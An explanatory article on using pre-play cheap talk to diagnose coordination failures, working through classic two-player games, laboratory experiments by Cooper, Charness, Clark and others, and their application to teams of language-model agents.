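# Using pre-play communication to find out why coordination breaks down

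## What is a communication test for coordination breakdown?

In a communication test, researchers compare the same game or task with and without a channel for messages to find out why agents fail to reach an outcome they all would have preferred. The agents may be people in a laboratory or, more recently, programs built on large language models that exchange text and act on someone's behalf. The method comes from experimental economics and uses game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

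The comparison is useful because an observer can seldom tell from a breakdown what caused it. Suppose two farmers share a drainage ditch and both want it cleared before the rains, but when the rains come it is still full of silt. The job may take two people, and each farmer may have stayed at home because he could not be sure the other would turn up. This is strategic uncertainty, which means not knowing what the other players will do, even when everyone knows what is at stake. Or one farmer may have wanted to dig on Saturday and the other on Sunday, so each went out on his own day and found nobody there. This is a distributional conflict, in which all players want to coordinate but prefer different ways of doing so. Or one man's digging may drain both fields, so that each farmer did better by leaving the work to his neighbour, even when sure that the neighbour would do his share. This is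 an incentive conflict. Finally, one of them may have misread the calendar or not known how to clear a ditch, which is a competence failure. The ditch looks the same in all four cases, but a telephone call beforehand would have helped in only some of them.

### Five small games

Game theorists distinguish the first three causes using games in which two players each choose between two actions. In the tables below, the rows are one player's actions and the columns are the other's. Each cell lists the row player's payoff, then the column player's. A payoff is a number for how much a player values the outcome. Both players know the table and choose at the same time.

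The simplest case is pure coordination. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, describe two colleagues, Susan and Roberto, who leave the same office in separate cars and want to eat together. With two equally good restaurants the game looks like this:

| | Roberto: Eatery 1 | Roberto: Eatery 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Susan: Eatery 1** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Susan: Eatery 2** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both ways of meeting are Nash equilibria, combinations of actions in which no player would gain by switching alone. The players' interests do not conflict. Their problem is equilibrium selection, because there are two good outcomes and Susan cannot tell from the payoffs which one Roberto has in mind. If each of them picks at random, they miss each other half the time and the average payoff drops from 3 to 1.5. Farrell and Rabin's town also has a worse diner by the railway station, where a meeting is worth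 only 1 to each. Meeting there is also an equilibrium, so players can succeed in coordinating and still do badly.

The stag hunt adds risk. Two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch hares alone. Crawford (2017), in *Modeling Strategic Communication*, uses these payoffs, which go back to the game theorist Robert Aumann:

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
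| **Hare** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Hunting stag together and hunting hares together are both equilibria, and both hunters prefer the first. But a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing, while hunting hares brings at least 7. If *p* is the chance that the partner hunts stag, then hunting stag is worth 9*p* on average and hunting hares is worth 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*), or 7 + *p*. Hunting stag is better only when *p* is above 7/8. A hunter who is 80% sure of his partner should therefore hunt hares, and two such hunters will each get 7. The problem is almost purely strategic uncertainty, and the players need reassurance. But a hare hunter gets 8 instead of 7 when the other hunts stag, so each would like the other to hunt stag whatever he himself plans to do, which matters once they start making promises.

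In battle of the sexes a couple wants to spend the evening together, but one of them prefers the fights and the other the ballet:

| | Fights | Ballet |
|---|---|---|
| **Fights** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ballet** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Both meetings are again equilibria, but the players now disagree about where to meet, though both still want to meet. There is also a third equilibrium in mixed strategies, where each player randomises with fixed probabilities. If the partner goes to the ballet with probability *q*, the row player expects 2(1 − *q*) from the fights and *q* from the ballet, and these are equal when *q* is 2/3. So each player goes to their own favourite with probability 2/3. They meet with probability only 4/9, and each expects a payoff of 2/3, which is less than either would get from meeting at the other's favourite. Crawford argues that when the players have no way to tell their roles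 apart, this is the only equilibrium that could describe what they do, since each of the others requires one particular player to give way. The players lack symmetry-breaking, which is something that gives players in identical positions different roles.

Chicken, which some authors call snowdrift, makes giving way more expensive. Two drivers approach a narrow bridge from opposite ends. The payoffs are those that Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, gave to language models, with names in place of their neutral labels for the actions:

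| | Yield | Press on |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **Press on** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

In each of the two pure-strategy equilibria, one driver yields and the other presses on. Each driver wants to be the one who presses on, so they have a distributional conflict, with more at stake than in battle of the sexes. They also have an incentive conflict, because the fair outcome, in which both yield, is not an equilibrium. A driver who is sure that the other will yield gains 2 by pressing on. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver presses on with probability 2/3, so both press on and get nothing with probability 4/9.

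The prisoner's dilemma leaves incentive conflict on its own. Farrell and Rabin present it as a choice of effort in a joint enterprise:

| | High effort | Low effort |
|---|---|---|
| **High effort** | 7, 7 | 5, 8 |
| **Low effort** | 8, 5 | 6, 6 |

Low effort is a dominant action, meaning that it gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does (8 instead of 7 if the partner works hard, 6 instead of 5 if not). The only equilibrium is therefore (6, 6), although both players would prefer (7, 7). Removing uncertainty does not help here, because a player who is certain that the partner will work hard still gets more from low effort.

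None of the five games represents competence failure, because they all assume that the players understand the payoffs and can carry out what they choose. Outside the laboratory, that assumption often fails. *CLASHarness* (2026), for example, tests how teams of computer-using AI agents handle conflicts in their work. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 failed more than 58% of the closing actions, frequently because they forgot to release a shared lock or to hand a task on to a sub-agent. An agent has no obvious gain from leaving a lock in place, so this seems to be a failure of competence rather than of incentives.

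### Adding and removing a channel

The messages in a communication test are usually cheap talk, which Farrell and Rabin define as costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable messages that may affect the listener's beliefs. Agranov's survey of the experiments, *Communication in Games*, adds that such messages neither limit what the players can do afterwards nor affect their payoffs. Susan can say "I'm off to Eatery 2" and drive to Eatery 1, and the payoff table stays the same. Talk can still change what the players end up with, but only by changing their beliefs. Roberto hears Susan, expects something different of her, and acts on that expectation.

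The experimenter runs two versions of the game with the same payoffs, players drawn from the same pool, and the same knowledge of the rules, but lets players send messages in only one. If players do better in that version, the improvement did not come from a change in payoffs. Agranov separates the question of whether communication changes outcomes from how much it changes them. Answering either question requires the version without messages as a baseline.

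Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, shows how carefully the test must be designed. In each of ten rounds, half of the participants marked A or B on a slip reading "I intend to play" and handed it in. Staff passed the slips to partners whom the senders could not identify, and everyone used the same black pen so that no one could recognise a mark. Both players chose only after the slips had been passed on. Partners changed every round, which left little room for building a reputation. Other participants played the same stag hunts without slips. Charness also used the slips in a prisoner's dilemma, to check whether people cooperated merely because they felt bound by what they had written. They did not, since cooperation followed the slips in the stag hunt but hardly ever in the dilemma.

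Lorè and colleagues applied the design to four small open-weight language models. They assigned the same four payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0) in a different order for each game, so the games differed in incentives but not in scale. In the version with talk, each agent wrote one sentence, and the program showed the sentences only after both agents had written theirs. In the silent version, the agents saw only the payoffs and the record of earlier rounds. The main measure was how often an agent switched its action from one round to the next. Two agents can repeat a bad outcome as steadily as a good one, so this measure alone cannot show whether talk repaired coordination.

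A test of coordination needs two measures. The coordination rate is the share of games in which the players' actions fit together. The joint payoff is the sum of what all players receive. In battle of the sexes, the two measures rise and fall together, since every meeting is worth 3 in total and every miss is worth nothing. In the stag hunt they can differ, because two hunters who both catch hares have coordinated but receive a joint payoff of 14 when 18 was available. In the prisoner's dilemma, a high rate of equilibrium play is itself the failure. In chicken, with the payoffs above, the total is 6 whether one driver yields or both do, so the joint payoff can be used to detect collisions but not to tell who yielded.

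The same test works on tasks that can't be written as a payoff table, though with weaker control. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) removed messages, scratchpad memory and reasoning from two models on hard tasks. Removing messages hurt the coordination score most. The score for general progress changed little, from 13.8% to 11.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 7.3% to 8.3% for Gemma 4, so someone who measured only progress would have concluded that communication had almost no effect. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) recommends a similar check for systems in use, which is to change the format of messages or remove channels and see how much the system depends on them. The weakness of these tests is that messages in an open-ended task can carry facts about the world as well as plans, so removing a channel may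 leave agents knowing less about the task as well as about each other.

### The simple rule

The tables suggest that if players coordinate once they can talk, the breakdown came from uncertainty about each other, and if talking changes nothing, it came from opposed interests. In the restaurant game, one message that the other player believes should raise the joint payoff from 3, the average under random choice, to 6. For two wary hunters, it should raise the joint payoff from 14 to 18. In the prisoner's dilemma, the joint payoff should stay at 12 however long the players talk.

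Economists have long held versions of this view. Charness says that cheap talk should work in some games, but not where interests conflict completely or where players would send the same message whatever they meant to do. Farrell and Rabin argue that conflicting interests make messages less credible and talk less successful. In *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, Duffy and Feltovich (2002) ran one design across the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken, and found talk more effective where the structure of the game gives players reason to believe it. The rule is still a hypothesis. Farrell and Rabin deny that even unlimited talk guarantees an efficient outcome. Agranov reports fairly strong agreement among experimenters that talk raises cooperation in social dilemmas, where the rule implies it should have no effect.

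Battle of the sexes poses a different problem, because it involves both of the causes that the rule is meant to separate. Each partner is unsure where the other will go, and they also disagree about where to go. If only one of them can speak, a message such as "I'm going to the fights" should settle the matter. The joint payoff rises to 3, so by the rule the cause was uncertainty, even though the two still disagree and the speaker gets the better of the outcome, 2 to 1. If both speak at once, they may name different places and do no better than before. By the same rule the cause is then conflict, although the couple and the payoffs are the same in both tests. *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1989) compared silence with one-way talk and with one and three rounds of two-way talk, and one-way talk did best.

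### Miscoordination and conflict among AI agents

For AI agents, the distinction matters because it determines what a designer should try to fix. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort failures of cooperation by the agents' objectives. Miscoordination occurs when agents have a mutual and clear objective but cannot align their behaviour to achieve it. Their preferences over outcomes must be identical, not just symmetrical. Two runners who both want a prize that only one can win have symmetrical preferences, while teammates who win or lose together have identical ones. Conflict occurs when agents' objectives overlap only in part and the outcome falls short of the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. This definition is broader than the everyday one and includes overfishing a lake as well as war.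 Hammond and colleagues treat failures that come from agents' incompetence or vulnerability separately from both.

An experiment on driving illustrates miscoordination. Researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, by now an old model, on American rules for making way for emergency vehicles and another on Indian ones, so one pulled over to the right and the other to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, even though neither model had anything to gain from blocking an ambulance. Copies without this training failed in 2 of 40.

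The usual remedies for miscoordination are communication, shared conventions and better models of what other agents will do. When agents have identical preferences, one can announce its action and the rest can follow, because the leader has no reason to lie and the followers have no reason to deviate. In a social dilemma, agents are still tempted to defect after the announcement, so for conflict Hammond and colleagues turn to changing incentives, commitments that others can trust, principles for choosing among rival solutions, and outside governance. They expect miscoordination to tend to fade as agents get better at communicating and reasoning about others, while conflict may get worse because more capable agents are also better at pursuing their own interests.

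The terminology is not standard. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "miscoordination" for handoffs in which one agent misreads the context another agent held and acts on that misreading. This is closer to a competence failure, and an extra channel would help little because the agents are already talking. The paper's example is a handoff of structured data in place of a paragraph of prose.

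The categories of Hammond and colleagues don't match the simple rule either. When a couple in battle of the sexes miss each other, they have partly different preferences and an outcome that both could improve on. This makes it a conflict by the definition above, even though one message from one partner could have prevented it. Hammond and colleagues name strategic uncertainty as one of the major causes of costly conflict, along with the inability to make credible commitments. A designer who finds that two agents have different objectives therefore still doesn't know whether talking would help them.

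## When does talk repair coordination, and who should speak?

Talking can help two agents coordinate even when they want different things. Its success depends on whether the listener has reason to believe the speaker and, when both speak, whether their announcements are compatible.

### What makes an announcement credible

Farrell and Rabin judge an announcement of intentions by two conditions. It is self-committing if the sender wants to act on it once the listener believes it. It is self-signalling if the sender wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. Someone who has made a self-committing promise to a trusting listener gains nothing by breaking it, and someone with other plans gains nothing by making a self-signalling promise in the first place. Farrell and Rabin regard an announcement that meets both conditions as highly credible. (Messages about private information, such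 as how much a player values an outcome, raise further problems.)

In battle of the sexes, "I'm going to the fights" meets both conditions. If the listener believes it and goes to the fights, the sender gets 2 by going too and nothing by going to the ballet. A sender who planned to go to the ballet would not want the listener to go to the fights, because they would miss each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, "I'll work hard" meets neither condition. The sender earns more from low effort whatever the listener does, and a sender who planned low effort would still gain if the promise persuaded the listener to work hard.

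The table applies the conditions to one announcement in each game, using the payoffs from the earlier tables.

| Announcement | Sender's payoff for keeping or breaking it, if the listener believes it | Self-committing? | Payoff to a sender who plans the opposite, if it sways the listener or fails to | Self-signalling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm going to the fights" (battle of the sexes) | 2 or 0 | yes | 0 or 1 | yes |
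| "I'll hunt stag" (stag hunt) | 9 or 8 | yes | 8 or 7 | no |
| "I'll press on" (chicken) | 5 or 3 | yes | 3 or 1 | no |
| "I'll work hard" (prisoner's dilemma) | 5 or 6 | no | 8 or 6 | no |

The stag hunt and chicken are mixed cases. A hunter whose partner trusts his promise to hunt stag does best to keep it. But a hunter who plans to hunt hares would like to make the same promise, because he gets 8 if his partner hunts stag and only 7 if his partner hunts hares. Similarly, a driver who plans to yield would like the other driver to think he will keep going.

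Listeners can ignore even a credible announcement. If they ignore every message, senders have no reason to choose their words with care, and if senders talk at random, listeners are right to ignore them. Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, calls such outcomes "babbling" equilibria. The usual methods for ruling out implausible equilibria don't remove them, because those methods are based only on payoffs, which cheap talk doesn't directly affect. Crawford considers experiments especially important for this reason.

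### Two credible announcements can collide

By these conditions, battle of the sexes looks like an easy case because either partner can credibly name either place, but talk can fail if they speak at the same time and name different places. In 1987, Joseph Farrell published a model of how much such simultaneous talk can achieve. As Crawford describes it, both partners announce where they intend to go. If they name the same place, they take the announcements literally and go there. If they name different places, they ignore the announcements and, if the rules allow, try another round. When no rounds are left, they play the mixed equilibrium of the game without talk.

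Farrell also assumed that both partners use the same strategy, because nothing in their situation tells them apart. This symmetry is easier to see if each announcement is described as insisting on one's own favourite or giving way to the other's, rather than as "fights" or "ballet". The partners name the same place only if one insists and the other gives way.

In the silent game, they have a 4/9 (44%) chance of meeting, and each expects a payoff of 2/3. Now suppose they have one round of announcements. Let *a* be the probability that each of them insists, and let *v* be the payoff each expects if the announcements clash. With a single round, *v* is 2/3, the payoff from the mixed equilibrium.

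- Insisting brings *v* if the other also insists and 2 if the other gives way. The average is *av* + 2(1 − *a*).
- Giving way brings 1 if the other insists and *v* if the other gives way too. The average is *a* + (1 − *a*)*v*.

A player will randomise between insisting and not insisting only if both are equally good. Setting their payoffs equal gives *a* = (2 − *v*)/(3 − 2*v*), so with *v* = 2/3 each partner insists 4/5 of the time. They meet if exactly one of them insists, which happens 2 × 4/5 × 1/5 = 32% of the time. In the other 68% of cases they fall back on the mixed equilibrium and meet 4/9 of the time, which adds another 30% and brings the total to 62%. Each partner's expected payoff is 4/5 × 2/3 + 1/5 × 2 = 14/15, or 0.93. As a check, a meeting gives the couple 3 in total, and half of 3 × 0.622 is 0.933.

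With two rounds, a clash in the first is less serious because the partners still have the second, so they expect 14/15 after a clash instead of 2/3. Substituting 14/15 for *v* in the formula gives the next line of the table, and repeating the step gives the last.

| Rounds of announcements | Chance that each insists in the first round | Chance of meeting | Expected payoff for each |
|---|---|---|---|
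| 0 | – | 44.4% | 0.667 |
| 1 | 80.0% | 62.2% | 0.933 |
| 2 | 94.1% | 66.4% | 0.996 |
| 3 | 99.6% | just under 66.7% | just under 1 |

Partners risk less by holding out when they have more rounds of talk, so they are more likely to hold out at the start. With three rounds ahead, they have less than a 1% chance of agreeing in the first.

Each player's expected payoff stays below 1, however many rounds they have. Giving way brings 1 if the other insists and *v* if not, and *v* starts out below 1, so the average of the two is also below 1. Insisting is worth as much as giving way, so neither player can expect more. The couple's joint payoff therefore stays below 2, and because each meeting is worth 3 to them jointly, they meet less than two-thirds of the time.

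The ceiling depends on how unequal the outcomes are. If the favoured partner got 3 instead of 2, then by the same steps the couple would coordinate 37.5% of the time without talk, 49% after one round, and at most 50% however many rounds they had.

Letting only one partner speak removes the difficulty if the listener believes them, because the speaker can name their own favourite outcome. Farrell generalised this in 1988. Suppose one player may suggest how everyone should play, and the others believe any suggestion that rational players could follow. If some equilibrium gives the speaker the best payoff they could reasonably hope for, they must get that payoff. In battle of the sexes, the silent partner gets less than the speaker but still gets 1, which is more than they would get if neither spoke or if both spoke for any number of rounds. A public suggestion from the experimenter can also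 break the symmetry.

### One speaker or two in the laboratory

Cooper and colleagues tested this in a 1989 battle of the sexes experiment, in which players could only send messages about which action they planned to take. Crawford reports that pairs coordinated 41% of the time without talk, 55% with one round of two-way talk, 63% with several rounds and 95% when only one player could speak. With one speaker, pairs almost always reached the speaker's favourite equilibrium. Cooper and colleagues' published summary is consistent with this ranking, and they also report that two-way talk produced more conflict than one-way talk.

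Crawford calls these results very close to predictions based on Farrell's models, but the match is less close than it appears because the predicted percentages depend on the stakes. The observed 41%, 55% and 63% are near the 44%, 62% and 67% predicted for payoffs of 2 and 1, but with payoffs of 3 and 1, the 63% would be well above the predicted maximum. The ranking of the treatments is therefore safer evidence for the theory than the closeness of the observed and predicted percentages.

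In the stag hunt, the ranking is reversed. *Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992) compared silence, one-way talk and two-way talk. Two players who both hunted stag received 1000 points each, while a player who hunted stag alone received nothing. A player who hunted hare received 800 whatever the partner did. Hunting stag was therefore the better choice only if a player was more than 80% sure that the partner would hunt stag too.

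| Share of pairs that coordinated | No talk | One-way talk | Two-way talk, one round | Two-way talk, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the sexes (either meeting) | 41% | 95% | 55% | 63% |
| Stag hunt (both hunt stag) | 0% | 53% | 90% | – |

Charness, who obtained the complete data for the stag hunt, notes that these percentages cover only the last 11 of 22 rounds. In the first 11, pairs reached the better outcome 65% of the time with one-way talk and 10% of the time without talk. One-way talk therefore worked somewhat better overall than the usual figure suggests, but it became less effective as players gained experience. Cooper and colleagues also overstate their result. They write in their summary that two-way talk "always" led to the better equilibrium, but it did so 90% of the time.

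Crawford explains the reversal by what the players need from talk. In battle of the sexes, they have to take different roles, one insisting and the other giving way, and a second announcement interferes with that. In the stag hunt, both players need to do the same thing and feel safe doing it. One announcement may reassure the hunter who hears it, but the hunter who made it still has to guess whether the other believed him. Two-way talk lets each hunter hear the other say "stag".

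### Can a promise to hunt stag be empty?

The 90% seems to contradict an argument that Robert Aumann published in 1990. In his version of the stag hunt, the one in the tables above, even a hare hunter wants the partner to hunt stag, and will say whatever encourages it. A cautious player who has already decided to hunt hares will therefore promise to hunt stag, just as a player who means it will. *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) describes the listener's conclusion as "he would say that anyway". The listener learns only that the speaker wants him to hunt stag, which he already knew. Aumann concluded that even a mutual agreement to hunt stag gives the players no information about what they will do.

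The argument persuaded John Harsanyi, one of the founders of the theory of equilibrium selection. He and Reinhard Selten had proposed that rational players choose an equilibrium that is better for everyone. In 1995, citing Aumann, he dropped this in favour of risk dominance. In the stag hunts described here, that means players who cannot be sure of each other choose the safer equilibrium, hunting hares.

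Farrell's reply depends on when the speaker decides what to do. If he chooses his action before his message, Farrell finds Aumann's criticism compelling. If he speaks first, the case is less clear. A hunter who has not yet decided may say "stag", expect his partner to believe it, and then find that hunting stag is his own best choice. Farrell and Rabin accepted the force of Aumann's argument but still suspected that talk would do a good deal to help the hunters coordinate. Charness considers both views internally consistent. A promise is worth keeping, and therefore worth believing, if players expect others to believe it but not if they expect disbelief, and theory does not predict which they will expect.

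Cooper and colleagues had not tested this, because their hare hunters received 800 points whatever the partner did and so had no reason to lie. Clark and colleagues changed only that feature. They had 160 people in Manchester play on computers, in sessions of 20, for ten rounds with a different partner each time. In half of the sessions, both players first completed the sentence "I intend to choose", knowing that it did not bind them. Participants saw the two actions labelled only by number, not as stag and hare. Clark and colleagues later ran two more sessions, one silent and one with talk, for a third game in which a hare hunter does better if the partner hunts hare too. The payoffs, in hunting terms, and the outcomes of the agreements were as follows.

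| | Hare, partner hunts hares | Hare, partner hunts stag | Stag, partner hunts hares | Stag, partner hunts stag | Agreements on stag that both players kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game I | 800 | 800 | 0 | 1000 | 137 of 148 (93%) |
| Game II | 700 | 900 | 0 | 1000 | 32 of 130 (25%) |
| Game III | 900 | 700 | 0 | 1000 | 18 of 25 (72%) |

Without talk, people played Games I and II in much the same way and mostly settled on hares. With talk, they made much the same announcements in both games, mostly "stag". But after both players promised to hunt stag, more than 96% of choices in Game I were for stag, compared with just under 50% in Game II. Talk raised the share of pairs who both hunted stag from 2% to 70% in Game I, but only from 5.5% to 18.5% in Game II.

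Game II gives players the reason to lie that Aumann described, and they were right to be wary. Hunting stag has the higher expected payoff in that game only if the partner hunts stag more than 87.5% of the time, and even after two promises the partner did so only about half the time. Game II is also slightly riskier than Game I, where the threshold is 80%, but that alone can hardly explain the gap, because people played the two games similarly when they couldn't talk.

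Talk also led more pairs in Game II to choose different actions, 47% instead of 27%, as some players trusted partners who then hunted hares. Multiplying the outcome frequencies by the payoffs gives an average joint payoff of about 1,298 points without talk and 1,276 with it, even though talk more than tripled the rate of joint stag hunting. In Game I, talk raised the average joint payoff from about 1,368 to 1,772.

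The surprising result of Game III is that credible talk can leave a worse equilibrium in place even when there is no conflict of interest. A player who intends to hunt hares in this game wants the partner to do the same, so both announcements are self-signalling and nobody gains from lying. Players mostly kept their agreements, but only about half of the announcements were for stag, and most play still ended up at hares, the safe choice. Clark and colleagues suspect that the safe payoff of 900 was too close to the 1000 for stag to make the risk worthwhile. They calculated from the observed choices that announcing "stag" would have been the better policy only if the safe payoff had been below about 850.

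### Speaking before or after choosing

Charness tested Farrell's point about timing in Barcelona, using one-way written messages and stag hunts in which every player wanted the partner to hunt stag. One version used Aumann's payoffs multiplied by ten. When senders wrote their messages before choosing an action, 95% of the messages were promises to hunt stag, and both players hunted stag in 282 of the 315 cases where the sender had promised to. Across all rounds of these sessions, pairs reached the better outcome 86% of the time, compared with 16% without messages. Players without messages earned hardly more than they would have by tossing coins. The riskiness of the game made little difference, although the confidence a player needed in the partner to justify hunting stag ranged from two-thirds to seven-eighths.

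Charness then had the senders record their actions before filling in the slips, and the receivers knew this. Senders still promised stag on 82% of the slips, but only 57% of those who promised it had chosen it, and pairs reached the better outcome 38% of the time. Results varied widely among the six groups of six players. Two hunted stag almost throughout, two quickly turned to hares, and two were still divided at the end. Treating each group as one observation, Charness could statistically distinguish these results from those of the sessions in which senders wrote their messages before choosing, but not from those of the sessions without messages.

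He sees no obvious theoretical reason why the order should matter, since neither player learns anything between the sender's two decisions. He suggests that once a sender has acted, everyone notices more easily that the message could be self-serving. A communication test may therefore show much less effect if the channel opens after the agents have settled their plans than if the same channel opens before.

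The Manchester and Barcelona results remain hard to reconcile. In Barcelona, Charness ran two sessions with Clark and colleagues' Game II payoffs and one-way talk, and pairs both hunted stag 84% of the time, compared with 18.5% in Manchester with two-way talk. He suggests, among other possible causes, that people may find it harder to draw conclusions from two simultaneous announcements, that they may trust a handwritten mark more than a computer message, and that students in the two cities may have expected different things of each other. The experiments differ in all of these respects at once. Aumann was right that a self-serving promise is fragile, but wrong if he meant that it can never work.

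### Words and past actions

When an announcement is not credible, players may learn more from a partner's past actions. In *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, Duffy and Feltovich compared the two in sessions of 20 people, who played ten rounds of each game with changing partners. In some sessions, one member of each pair announced an intended action. In others, one member saw what the partner had done in the previous round against someone else. A control group received no information. In the stag hunt, a player who hunted hare earned 55 points whatever the partner did, so players lacked the incentive to lie that worried Aumann.

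| | Stag hunt | Chicken | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages that matched the sender's action | 89% | 54% | 63% |
| Past actions that matched the current one | 80% | 67% | 72% |
| Payoff efficiency: no information | 45% | 70% | 11% |
| Payoff efficiency: talk | 80% | 74% | 26% |
| Payoff efficiency: past actions | 64% | 78% | 27% |

Payoff efficiency is the joint payoff on a scale from the lowest possible total (0%) to the highest (100%). Words predicted behaviour better than past actions did in the stag hunt and worse in the other two games, as the authors had expected from the two conditions of credibility. The payoffs rank in the same order, but each figure comes from only three to five sessions, and none of the differences in payoffs between talk and observation is statistically significant at the 5% level. The gain from talk in the prisoner's dilemma is a separate puzzle,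 because an announcement of cooperation there meets neither condition.

In chicken, the message "I'll press on" is self-committing but not self-signalling. By Farrell's reasoning, a single speaker who sends it should get the other driver to yield. But listeners who heard it yielded only 30% of the time. They had reason to doubt it, since 57% of the senders who said they would press on then yielded. Against senders who said this, pressing on brought an average of 62.7 points and yielding 61.4. One-way talk raised coordination in chicken only from 48% to 53%, whereas it almost eliminated failures in battle of the sexes.

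Past behaviour predicted cooperation whether or not anyone was watching. Even in the control group's stag hunt, players who had cooperated in one round did so again 81% of the time, while those who had not cooperated did so 25% of the time. A track record is therefore hard to fake without some sacrifice, although players in these experiments had little chance to build one with a particular partner.

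### What the better direction reveals

Experimenters can learn more about why coordination fails by running one-way and two-way versions of the same game than by adding only one kind of communication. If pairs do better with one speaker than with two, they probably lacked a way to break the symmetry between them. If they do better with two, they probably lacked reassurance. Showing only that one-way talk helps does not identify the cause, because it also worked well in Charness's stag hunts, where the players needed reassurance.

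Talk can repair coordination even when the players' interests conflict. In battle of the sexes, one-way talk reduced failures from 59% of games to 5%, but the conflict over who gets the larger payoff remained. An experimenter can detect this conflict by looking at who receives what. If the speaker almost always gets the larger payoff, the experimenter can let the other player speak instead. In battle of the sexes, this switch swaps the players' payoffs of 2 and 1, whereas in the restaurant game it may change where they eat but not their payoffs.

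The reassurance half of the rule has exceptions. In a second type of coordination game, which had what they call a cooperative strategy, Cooper and colleagues (1992) found that one-way talk led more pairs to the better equilibrium, while two-way talk did not always reduce coordination failures. Bjedov, Madiès and Villeval (2015), in *Communication and Coordination in a Two-Stage Game*, cite a stag hunt by Burton and colleagues in which two-way talk did worse than one-way talk. Together with the contrast between Manchester and Barcelona, these results suggest that a second speaker does not always reassure players, and may also give them a conflicting announcement to worry about.

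Whether one player or both can write may stop mattering when the same people meet repeatedly and can write what they like. Bjedov and colleagues had fixed pairs play 20 periods of a game in which the best joint result required opposite choices at each of two stages and left one player with more than the other. Without talk, almost half of the pairs failed to resolve the conflict. In some pairs, both players could chat for a minute before each period, and in others only the player who had done better in a preliminary task could write. Players reached the best joint result about 86% of the time with two-way talk and 87% with one-way talk. Many pairs took turns getting the larger payoff, which a single announcement in a one-shot game cannot arrange. So if one-way and two-way talk work equally well in a long-running system, its designer can't conclude that nobody disagreed about the shares.

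A one-way channel singles out one player as well as carrying a message. In *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1993) offered one player a certain payment as an alternative to playing, to test whether turning it down would signal what that player intended to do. They found only limited support for this. Part of the effect arose because only one player had the offer, which was enough to draw attention to one of the equilibria. The same could happen when only one player can send a message. To separate this effect from that of the message itself, an experimenter could tell both players which of them is the speaker and then deliver no message.

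## How much can talk convey as preferences diverge?

Players can also talk about facts that only one of them knows, rather than about what they intend to do. Suppose one of the two farmers has walked the ditch and knows how much silt is in it, while his neighbour, who hasn't, must decide how many hours to dig. Both want more digging when there is more silt, but the farmer who looked always wants his neighbour to dig a little longer than the neighbour would choose. The neighbour therefore has some reason to listen to him, but also to suspect that he is overstating the silt.

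Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much information can pass between two such people. In what economists call the Crawford–Sobel model, a sender learns the state of the world and sends a costless message. A receiver, who knows only the odds, then chooses an action that affects them both. In every equilibrium the sender in effect divides the possible states into intervals and tells the receiver only which interval the true state lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist, but confirmed the theorem.)

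### How the intervals arise

Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) use a simple version of the model in their survey of the experiments, *Strategic Information Transmission*, which has the same main title as the original paper. The state *t* is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The receiver's payoff from action *a* is −(*t* − *a*)², so his ideal action is *t*. The sender's payoff is −(*t* + *b* − *a*)², so her ideal action is *t* + *b*, where *b* is called the bias.

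A sender with any bias above zero cannot credibly report the exact state. If the receiver believed every report, a sender with a bias of 0.05 who saw 0.40 would report 0.45. If he learned to subtract 0.05, she would add 0.10. A vaguer report that names only an interval can be credible, because a sender who exaggerates has to move up a whole interval, and the receiver may then overshoot what she wants.

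- A receiver who knows only that the state lies in some interval does best to choose its midpoint.
- A sender whose state is exactly on the cut-off between two intervals must be indifferent between the two midpoints. Otherwise senders just to one side of the cut-off would prefer the other message. Her ideal action, the cut-off plus *b*, must therefore lie halfway between the midpoints.
- If the lower interval has length *L* and the upper one length *M*, the midpoints lie *L*/2 below the cut-off and *M*/2 above it. The point halfway between them is (*M* − *L*)/4 above the cut-off. Setting this equal to *b* gives *M* = *L* + 4*b*.

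So each interval is 4*b* longer than the one below it. If there are *n* intervals and the lowest has length *L*, their lengths add up to *nL* + 2*bn*(*n* − 1), which must equal 1. Since *L* must be positive, *n* intervals are possible only if 2*bn*(*n* − 1) is less than 1.

With a bias of 1/20, this expression is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so at most three distinct messages are possible. The lowest interval has length (1 − 0.6)/3, or 0.13, and the others have lengths 0.33 and 0.53, which puts the cut-offs at about 0.13 and 0.47. The farmer can in effect say "a little silt", "a fair amount" or "a lot", and "a lot" covers more than half of all cases. With a bias of 1/4, the upper of two intervals would have to be longer than the lower by 1, the whole range, which leaves no length for the lower one, so at that bias or above, messages give the receiver no information.

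| Bias | Most messages that can survive | Cut-offs | Receiver's average squared error | Share of the variance in the state that he learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 7 | six, between 0.02 and 0.74 | 0.003 | 96% |
| 1/20 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.016 | 81% |
| 1/8 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.036 | 56% |
| 1/4 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 | 0% |

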